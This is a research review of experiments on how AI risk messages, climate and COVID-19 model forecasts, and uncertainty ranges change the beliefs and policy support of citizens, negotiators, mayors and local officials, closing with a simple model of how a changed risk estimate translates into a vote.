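All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the largest effect, though the differences among the three were not significant. Its readers tended to think that regulation would work better, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

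If this is right, a reader needs to believe both that the danger is real and that a safety measure will work. The full output of a risk model could help with both, whereas a single p(doom) covers only the danger. The student also noted that Republicans perceived more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation, so perceived risk cannot be the only influence on support.

The evidence for why the hopeful article worked is weaker than the evidence that it did. The student randomly assigned the articles, but not people's views about whether regulation works. Someone who already likes regulation will probably say both that it works and that she supports it. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so the articles may have differed in other ways that mattered. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations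 between the articles. The student also warns that the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

### A contest between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

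Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This fits the automation experiments in which people responded more to threats to their own jobs, and Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely.

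Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed a belief or an attitude. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have had to call one in each round the least compelling. If a message about jobs raised support for mandatory testing by 6 points and one about extinction raised it by 4, the second would rank lower even though it also raised support. A message could also rank high without raising support, since a worker may find a message about jobs compelling and conclude that she should retrain. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people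 rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action.

The averages also depend on which messages represented each theme. One unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled down the score for mental health, and the other two messages averaged about zero. A different set of three messages about extinction might have scored higher or lower.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The result supports the strategy they recommend, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But they also take extinction seriously and would have had good reason to welcome a strong result for extinction.

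### Varying only the number

No published experiment seems to have given members of the public the same description of an AI catastrophe and varied only its probability, such as 1% for one group and 10% for another, or varied only the share of experts who are worried. The appeal to expert opinion in AI Impacts' polls comes closest, but everyone who read it saw the same figure, 5%. Its weak performance could be due to that figure, to distrust of experts, or to chance in a group of about 45 people.

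Researchers could test whether the size of a risk estimate changes public attitudes toward AI safety measures without inventing numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Half the participants could see the 5% estimate and half the 10% estimate.

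The same survey's findings can be reported as a probability or as a share of experts. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of catastrophe, or that more than four in ten see a chance of at least 10%. A reader whose initial estimate is 24% has a clear reason to lower it after reading the first sentence. The second might well alarm her more, because it draws attention to the most worried researchers and gives no upper limit for their estimates.

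An experiment that showed one group a 1% estimate and another a 10% estimate would need a large sample. The AI researchers' answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points, and the public's probably vary at least as much. If people had a learning weight of 0.32, as they did for a recession forecast, the two groups' average answers would differ by 2.9 points. Detecting that difference would take about 1,300 people per group. Adjusting for people's first answers would roughly halve that number if those answers were stable enough. With a learning weight of 0.1 and without that adjustment, the experiment would need more than 13,000 people per group.

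Researchers would also need to measure support for a safety measure, because a number could change that support without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. This comparison might convince someone who already thought the risk was 10% that it was intolerable, without changing her estimate. An experiment could test this by telling all participants that the risk is 10% and giving half of them the comparison with a plane as well.

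## Citizens shown climate and epidemic models

Citizens have seen far more output from risk models on climate and epidemics than on AI. Climate scientists have published projections of warming for decades, and in the spring of 2020 newspapers around the world printed projections of COVID-19 deaths. Researchers have tested how people respond when scientists admit doubt about a projection, when the projection changes, and when politicians attack it. This evidence comes from fields other than AI, and most of it concerns trust in numbers rather than support for a particular measure.

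### Political attacks and changed projections

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments conducted with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. The experiments measured trust in science and support for using COVID-19 models to guide decisions about lockdowns and reopening.

In one experiment, some people read that Democratic governors had questioned the accuracy of COVID-19 models, and others read the same about Republican governors. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, reports that the Democrats' criticism reduced support for science, while the Republicans' did little harm. Another experiment used real statements by Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, and John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas.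 Cuomo's statement cut support for using models to guide reopening by 13%, according to Cornell University's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). It is unclear whether this means 13 percentage points or 13% of the original level of support.

Kreps and Kriner think people expected Republicans to criticise the models and so learned little from their criticism. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose a reader thinks a model is 70% likely to be sound. She expects a Republican governor to criticise a sound model 60% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. For a Democratic governor, she expects 5% and 30%. Criticism from the Republican should lower her estimate to 64%, and criticism from the Democrat should lower it to 28%.

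By the same reasoning, praise from a Republican governor should have been persuasive, but it had no detectable effect. Either expectations are only part of the explanation, or the experiments were too small. They averaged about 1,200 people each. If an experiment split that many people into four groups of 300, it could reliably detect only changes in support of more than 11 percentage points.

Dolan also reports an apparent backlash among Democrats, who became more supportive of the models and of science after reading that Republican governors had questioned the models. This could be chance, since it appeared in a subgroup. These Democrats may also have honestly inferred that the models were sound, if they thought those governors mostly attacked sound models.

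People may least expect safety researchers to criticize a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. If a safety researcher called such an estimate worthless, that would probably damage its credibility more than the same remark from a developer.

The other experiments concerned the message itself. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* reports that one covered reversals caused by new scientific findings, and two compared ways of handling uncertainty. Some messages made the worst case seem very likely, which the researchers call catastrophizing. Others used uncertainty to discredit the projections or only acknowledged the uncertainty.

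According to the Cornell release, catastrophizing raised support for using models in policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. But Kreps and Kriner warn that reversals in projections may weaken such gains or even reduce trust in science.

The effect is less clear when a politician simply admits that a model is uncertain. Medical News Today reports that such admissions made people less likely to trust the science, while Kreps said in the Cornell release that leaders could admit uncertainty without undermining confidence. The paper's abstract says only that emphasising uncertainty can erode trust in some contexts, so the wording probably matters.

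Scientific American's *Leading with the Unknowns in COVID-19 Models* argues for admitting uncertainty clearly, even though this makes an estimate less reassuring, because people are then less likely to blame scientists when the estimate turns out wrong.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that compared ways of expressing uncertainty about a number. In the first, people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or past global warming. Those who read about unemployment saw an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only this estimate, another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

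The table gives the combined effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with a number presented without any uncertainty.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in the people who produced it. The verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust more, perhaps because readers had to guess how wrong the number might be. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people can reasonably trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. A hedge that makes a fairly precise number seem like guesswork is a bigger problem for communicators.

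AI risk models often produce very wide ranges, and one of the experiments tested such a range. People who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, did not trust the number significantly less than people who saw only the 116,000. Trust was significantly lower among people who saw the same range written as 116,000 ± 99,000. But with about 150 people per group, the difference between the formats could be chance, and the ± format did not significantly reduce trust in a later experiment on migration.

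In the migration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but did not react differently to the uncertainty. This is encouraging for AI, where readers will also start with different opinions. The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the reported rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

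People can react to ranges in opposite ways, which an average can hide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports a re-analysis of earlier studies in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Ranges can also make a risk seem larger. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* describes research by Johnson and Slovic in which people perceived more risk when shown a range than when shown a single estimate, and regarded the top of the range as the most reliable figure. Other studies it cites had mixed results. If people read AI estimates this way, Lohn may be right that reporting a high Plausibility would increase demand for aggressive policy. Demand would increase because people mistook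 an upper limit for the best estimate.

Nearly all the numbers in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments described the past or present. Surveying more people can make an estimate of unemployment more precise, but no survey can do the same for a forecast of a catastrophe in 2080. Sea level forecasts are a closer comparison to that kind of forecast.

### Admitting that the full extent is unknown

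In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019), the psychologist Lauren Howe and four colleagues gave 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea level rise over the next hundred years. One group read that global warming would raise sea level by about 4 feet. Another also read a worst case. A third read both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

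Half the participants then read a second passage, which said that storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes inland) could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) reports that the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who saw both the best and worst cases than among those who saw only the 4-foot estimate. Among those who saw both cases and also read about storm surge, the share was 4.9 points lower than for the 4-foot estimate alone, so the second passage lowered the share by 12.8 points.

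The full range also made people consider sea level rise a more serious problem, according to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an article by one of the researchers. Giving only the worst case did not bring the same gain in trust. Scientists may have seemed more believable when they admitted that things could turn out better than expected as well as worse.

These effects need replicating. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the six combinations of messages, each group had about 195 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 5 points. The 4.9-point fall could easily be chance, while the 12.8-point gap is less likely to be. The storm-surge passage also described another danger and made the text longer, so the admission of ignorance may not account for the whole effect.

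An honest report on AI catastrophe would resemble the storm-surge version more than the full-range version. To set a best and worst case for sea level, scientists need to know roughly how oceans and ice respond to heat. AI risk modellers have no comparable knowledge of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A reader who sees "at least 2%" learns the lower end of the range and is told that nobody knows the upper end. The cyber models come closer to the full-range version because they report a distribution of losses.

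Modellers could avoid the loss of trust by leaving out the admission, but that would mislead readers about how much is known. It might be better to express the ignorance in numbers. Lohn's method would let an expert report a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, and van der Bles and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that people would accept this more readily than a verbal admission. But people might take such a wide range as another way of saying that nobody knows. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same estimate of AI risk and stating the ignorance in words to one and in numbers to the other.

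### Running the model oneself

People can also use a model instead of reading about it. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) studied *World Climate*, an exercise in which participants play delegates at the United Nations climate talks. They represent China, India, the United States, the European Union, the other developed countries, or the other developing countries.

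Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides what to do about forests and how much money to give to a climate fund or seek from it. A facilitator enters the pledges into a climate model called C-ROADS, which takes about a second to calculate the warming by 2100. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always miss the target of 2°C and often lead to about 3.3°C. The delegates ask why, negotiate again and see a new result.

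Participants are often surprised that carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising after emissions start to fall. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions are about twice as large as the amount that land and oceans remove, like a tap that pours in 10 litres a minute while 5 drain away. If the tap is turned down to 7.5 litres a minute, the water still rises, but more slowly.

The study covered 39 sessions in eight countries. Each session lasted between an hour and a half and three hours, and participants answered a survey before and after. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the gain in standard deviations.

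| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows its effects | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (worry, fear, anger, personal importance) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

People whose sense of urgency or hope rose more also showed larger gains in their intention to act, which meant planning to cut their own emissions, discuss climate change or take political action. A gain in urgency one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain in intention 0.34 standard deviations larger, compared with 0.19 for hope. Gains in knowledge were not significantly related to gains in intention once the researchers controlled for the other gains.

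Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that feelings motivate action and knowledge alone does not, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants already scored 0.89 on knowledge of the effects of climate change, so they had little room to improve, which makes any relation between knowledge gains and intention hard to detect. Participants who are in an enthusiastic mood during the second survey will also report more urgency and more intention, whatever they have learned. Knowledge may also increase intention by increasing urgency. Larger gains in knowledge of the effects went with larger gains in urgency (0.28). If both this link and the one between urgency and intention (0.34) are causal, a gain of one standard deviation in knowledge would raise intention by about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.10.

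The exercise seemed to work for people whose politics might make them resist it. Among American participants, 40% opposed government regulation of markets. Before the exercise, 65% of these opponents knew that people cause climate change, compared with 86% of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards, the figures were 82% and 91%. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in knowledge, urgency or intention after the exercise. The gap had narrowed but may not have closed, because opponents still scored lower on all three measures and the researchers used a very strict significance threshold to account for running 104 tests.

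More basically, the study had no control group, so some of the gains could come from repeating the survey or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Members of the research team led many of the sessions. Only 42% of the 2,042 participants provided usable surveys, and more than half had chosen to attend or had enrolled in a course on climate or sustainability. Participants required to attend for unrelated courses showed similar gains, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

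The lack of a control group matters especially for the most impressive results. The third of participants with the lowest initial urgency gained 0.86 standard deviations, while the third with the highest gained nothing. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of room for improvement at the top. But some people score low on a first survey by chance, because they misread a question or are in an unusual mood, and they tend to score higher the second time even if nothing happens in between. The same process lowers the scores of people who began unusually high, and average urgency in the top third did fall slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87.

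To test whether the output of C-ROADS mattered, researchers could run the same negotiation with and without it. A control group that did nothing would not be enough, because participants also heard a presentation about climate change, argued with one another for much of the session and spent an hour or more thinking about the subject. Researchers would also need to find out whether people acted on their intentions, and whether real climate negotiators, who have instructions from their governments, respond like students playing them.

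An AI version could have participants play developers and regulators, choose safeguards and watch the expected losses change. It might produce hope as well as urgency, since participants would see that some choices reduce the danger. The hopeful article in the Oxford dissertation seemed to work similarly.

But in an AI version, a player who disliked regulation could make the danger seem small without choosing an implausible value. In the invented cybercrime example, the highest plausible success rate gave an annual loss nearly four times as large as the lowest did. *World Climate* mostly avoids this weakness. Users of C-ROADS can change scientific assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but physics and past temperatures limit the plausible values.

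### Checking projections against events

The climate model C-ROADS closely reproduces greenhouse gas and temperature records since 1850. This gives citizens good reason to trust its calculation of warming from emissions, though past accuracy cannot show what people will choose to emit.

Epidemic models can be tested sooner, because a projection of next month's deaths can be checked within weeks. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* says two influential models, from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, greatly exaggerated outcomes such as daily deaths. Grist's *The real reason why coronavirus models can get it wrong* defends the Imperial team against the charge that it wrongly predicted millions of deaths. The team's highest figures assumed that nobody would act to slow the virus, but governments and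 citizens did a great deal.

A forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* points out that carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of a storm, but wearing a mask can change the course of an epidemic. A warning about AI could likewise lead to a rule that prevents the harm, and then look like a false alarm. Modellers could reduce this risk by publishing estimates with and without the rule, as SaferAI's approach allows.

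The public still seems to trust epidemic models. In the British survey *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, 65% of one group of 504 people rated the use of these models in pandemic policy at least 7 out of 10 for reliability. Yet 46% said they knew too little about how the models had been used. Many people evidently trust models they know little about, which would make them easier to persuade with an AI estimate, whether it is good or bad.

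Estimates of AI catastrophe rest largely on expert judgment that nobody can yet check, so they should change a careful reader's mind less than a projection from a well-tested climate model. But many Americans in these experiments already had firm, partisan opinions about climate change and COVID-19. Opinions about AI may be easier to change if they are less settled. The effects found in climate and epidemic research could therefore be larger or smaller than the effects for AI, and nobody has measured which.

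The difference also matters for catastrophizing. An epidemiologist who exaggerates may lose credibility within a month, whereas no event before 2100 could refute a 10% chance of catastrophe by that year. People who warn of catastrophe often also make shorter-term predictions that the public will be able to check, such as when AI will automate programming. But, as in the 2022 tournament, readers may not be able to judge whose estimate of catastrophe to believe from good records on short-term questions.

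## Officials shown model forecasts and study results

Officials are harder to recruit for experiments than citizens, but an official who changes her mind may be able to change a rule. Researchers have shown officials climate forecasts and the results of policy trials, and in two cases they also checked what the officials' governments did afterwards. None of those studies was about AI, so their evidence is indirect. The direct evidence on AI in this section is a survey of local politicians.

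### Climate negotiators in Paris

The closest test took place at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. About half were negotiators, and eight of those led their delegations.

Each policymaker first estimated the chance that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their pledges. The interviewer then described a scenario in which emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030 and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. The policymakers then estimated the four probabilities again, this time assuming those emissions.

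The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, and each group saw a different chart. All three charts had a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean. The first showed nothing else, the second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

After seeing the chart, 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved toward them, and 18% repeated their first answers. Bosetti and colleagues measure the distance between sets of probabilities rather than calculating a learning weight. The average distance from the forecasts fell from 0.41 to 0.32, a drop of about 22%. The policymakers' answers moved by 0.21 on average but ended up 0.09 closer to the forecasts, so much of the movement was not toward them.

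Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who was not a climate scientist and had no private information about the models should have adopted the forecasts. This seems a little strict, because 30 models can share a mistake. But such doubts would justify spreading the probabilities more widely, and do not explain why people stayed close to their first answers.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The first question did not specify emissions after 2030, but the second did, so a negotiator's expectation that emissions would fall may have affected both answers. Only 18% of the policymakers gave first estimates that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. All the participants saw the forecasts, so the experiment cannot show how much their answers would have changed without them.

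The comparison between charts is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. Policymakers who saw every model's prediction were more likely to move toward the forecasts than those who saw only the box, but this effect was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' four measures. Showing just the outlying models made no difference. An AI risk model could similarly show each expert's estimate as a dot. But the climate models broadly agreed, and a chart of widely scattered AI estimates might have the opposite effect.

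In May 2016, the researchers repeated the experiment with more than a hundred European MBA students taking part in a simulated climate negotiation. The students' first answers were similar to the policymakers', but their second answers were closer to the forecasts, and a quarter of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly. The choice of chart made no difference to the students, so testing only students would have missed its effect on policymakers.

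Policymakers were more confident in their first answers than students were, which may explain part of the difference. Confidence does not explain why active negotiators tended to stay further from the forecasts than other policymakers at the conference, since the two groups were equally confident. Negotiators may have hesitated to give a probability that conflicted with their country's position. An official who represents her government in talks on AI safety could hesitate for the same reason, and a researcher could not easily tell whether she disbelieved the number or just preferred not to endorse it.

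The experiment measured beliefs, not support for any climate policy. The median policymaker thought there was only an 8% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, yet the conference adopted the goal of keeping it "well below 2°C". The two are compatible, since someone may support a target precisely because they expect the world to miss it.

### Good news and wide ranges

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people, most of them recruited at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

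In the main experiment, participants imagined a programme meant to raise school enrolment, such as cash payments to families, and said how likely various effects were. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies. The researchers randomly set one result two percentage points above or below the participant's expectation. They also varied whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

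An ideal reader would give a result the same weight whether it was better or worse than expected. Participants gave about 0.17 more weight to results that were better than expected. This estimate leaves out people whose answers implied a weight below −0.5 or above 1.5. When Vivalt and Coville kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Only 55% of the answers implied a weight in that range, so the measurements were noisy.

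An ideal reader would also change their view less in response to an imprecise result than a precise one. Participants seem to have paid too little attention to precision, but the evidence for this is weaker, and only one of the three main tests was significant. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical participant with both biases who read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1, and her range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow. In the invented cybercrime example, an official who neglected precision would be almost as confident in the $96m estimate if plausible losses ranged from $51m to $192m as if they ranged from $90m to $102m.

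Participants did respond to wide intervals when they had to allocate money. In another part of the study, 308 people saw results from real studies and divided a small fund among cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers later carried out one person's choice. People who saw estimates one point higher gave 7 percentage points more of the fund to cash transfers. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8 points less to cash transfers and about 6 points more to further research. An official who sees a very uncertain estimate of AI risk may likewise prefer to pay for more studies and postpone a safety measure.

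It is hard to predict whether a preference for good news would make an official favour an AI rule more or less than the evidence warrants. She might give too much weight to low estimates of the danger, which would reduce her support for the rule, and to high estimates of what a safeguard would achieve, which would increase it.

Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no clear differences in how biased the groups were, but the study included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate one.

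In a follow-up, online workers bid for information about a programme. They bid more for a 99% confidence interval than for the 95% interval that conveyed the same precision, so they evidently misunderstood the percentages. They did somewhat better when they saw sample sizes. AI risk modellers cannot easily use sample sizes in this way, because consulting more experts may only repeat an error that the experts share.

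### Mayors who paid for evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth very roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. They offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones.

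The officials gave an average weight of 0.37 to the first study they saw. This is similar to the 0.32 and 0.39 that participants in other experiments gave to professional forecasts of recession and inflation, so the officials were not unusually resistant to new evidence. They gave a second study less weight, 0.26, which makes sense because they had already learned something from the first.

Individual officials responded very differently. Of the officials, 28% did not change their estimates, 15% moved them away from the study's result, and 13% moved them past it. Some of those who moved away may have made careless mistakes. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news. This finding may differ from Vivalt and Coville's because the Brazilian officials saw real studies, or because neither experiment measured this bias precisely.

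Officials may care who endorses a finding as well as how large it is. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment that was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the total effect of most such programmes. A legislator might be influenced more by an adviser who vouches for an AI risk model than by the size of the model's estimate.

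The second Brazilian experiment measured what governments did. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and the trials showing that they work. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was using such letters. About 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using them. Attending the session raised the probability that a mayor's town used the letters by 10 percentage points. Across the towns of all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the average increase was about 4 points.

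This is good evidence that presenting research can change policy, but weaker evidence that the numbers caused the change. The session also reminded mayors about the letters and implied that a respected organisation favoured using them. No group heard a recommendation without the research, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked as well.

The letters were also easy to adopt because they were cheap, a mayor could introduce them on her own authority, and they brought in revenue. A law requiring AI companies to test their systems needs a legislative majority and imposes costs immediately, while its main benefit is the harm it prevents. So a session that persuaded legislators just as well would probably change policy less.

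### Cities that ran their own trials

A city has even more reason to trust a trial it ran itself. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve government services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the messages and dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. After each trial, the team presented the results to the city's leaders.

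The cities later used the tested messages in only 27% of cases. The table compares adoption rates with the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners, using figures from a summary by DellaVigna and colleagues.

| | Number of trials | Adopted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not significant | 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive effect, significant | 33 | 30% | 47% |
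| City had not sent such a message before | 52 | 12% | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message | 21 | 67% | 41% |

Cities adopted messages with a significant positive effect only 5 percentage points more often than other messages. The margin of error is about 20 points, so the results may have had a moderate influence on adoption, but probably less than the predictions implied. Cities also adopted messages with larger effects more often (38% for the top third and 17% for the bottom third), but this difference was not significant either.

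Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered much more. A city that did already had someone to send it and only had to change the wording, while other cities had to set up a new process after the trial ended. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. The gap was just as large between messages in the same city, so it does not simply reflect differences between well-run and badly run cities.

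Ignorance of the results does not seem to be the main reason cities failed to adopt successful messages. Several staff members said they remembered their trial's results years later, and in 14 of 15 cases they were right. The researchers also asked staff in cities that had not adopted a successful message what would have helped. A key answer was for leaders to make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence was among the least helpful options. Because the cities did not adopt all the messages that worked, they gained only a third of the possible improvement.

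A study of AI risk estimates needs to record both beliefs and adoption. Measuring only these officials' beliefs would have made the trials look much more influential than they were, while measuring only adoption could have wrongly suggested that officials had learned nothing. If inertia works the same way for AI, an estimate will have more effect where an agency already reviews AI systems and can tighten an existing requirement than where a legislature must first create the agency.

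### Local politicians and AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships the same questions in 2022 and 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 500 officials answered each time.

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
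| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points is nearly three times the effect of a pessimistic politician's speech on the public's demand for intervention in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. The share of officials expecting AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative overall also rose, from 35% to 55%.

The survey tracks change over time, but it does not test the effect of forecasts or risk estimates because the researchers did not show officials any. Officials could have changed their views because they had used ChatGPT, followed the news or listened to party colleagues. The results still show that officials' attitudes to regulating AI can change considerably within about a year, including among Republicans, who had been less favourable.

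Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation. Officials from both parties could therefore accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about what to do. Across the two surveys, 72% of officials thought rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" would be beneficial, so there may be more agreement on safety rules than on other policies.

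Fifty-two percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues see this as a reason to train them. It may also mean that many held their prior views weakly and would have shifted them substantially toward a credible estimate. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study a risk model.

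### A duty to estimate risk

Some officials and AI companies will see risk estimates because rules call for them. Jackson and colleagues explain that the European Union's Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to both model and estimate the systemic risks, or large-scale harms, from their most advanced AI models. The methods are supposed to be "state of the art", but the code does not define them. California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul also call for risk assessments but leave most of the method open.

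These requirements show that the people who wrote them expect risk assessments to be useful, but not that an estimate changes what a company or regulator decides. A company could calculate the risk after deciding to release a system, or assign the calculation to staff who have no say in the release. The American cities had precise results from their own trials and still seldom acted on them. However, building a risk model could lead engineers to fix a weakness before anyone calculates the final number, and the published estimate would not show that this had happened.

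To show that an estimate changed a company's decision, a researcher would need a record of what the company planned before seeing the estimate and what it did afterwards. The researcher would also have to rule out other causes, such as a failed safety test, an incident or public pressure. A company could make this easier by announcing in advance which result would delay a release.

Suppose that in the invented cybercrime example, a developer had promised to delay its system if AI added more than $50m to expected annual losses. The estimate is $56m without the safeguard and $25m with it, so the developer would have to add the safeguard or wait. But it would also have a strong reason to re-examine its assumptions. If it lowered the assumed success rate of attacks from 15% to 8%, which is still within the plausible range, the estimated added loss would fall to $11m and it could release the system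 without the safeguard. A promise like this would be more convincing if someone independent of the developer chose the inputs.

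## From a changed belief to support for a measure

Suppose the legislator who raised her estimate of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 4% now has to vote on mandatory testing of AI systems. The higher estimate gives her more reason to vote yes, but her vote also depends on how much of the danger she thinks testing would remove and what it would cost. If she reasons consistently, she supports the measure when

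chance of catastrophe × share of it that the measure removes > cost

Suppose a stakeholder will vote for testing only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.5 percentage points, and she thinks it would remove a tenth of the danger. Testing would lower the chance by 0.2 points if her estimate is 2% and by 0.4 points if it is 4%, so she votes no both times. A colleague who shares these assumptions but whose estimate rises from 20% to 26% votes yes both times. In this example, news about the danger changes a vote only if it moves someone's estimate across 5%.

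She would also vote yes at 4% if she came to believe that testing removes a fifth of the danger, because testing would then lower it by 0.8 percentage points. If she thinks testing is useless, she won't vote yes however high the estimate of the danger is.

Hardly anyone does this calculation, and a seven-point survey scale can detect shifts in the strength of support that would not change a vote. But the formula shows how people can take a number seriously and still give the same answer about policy.

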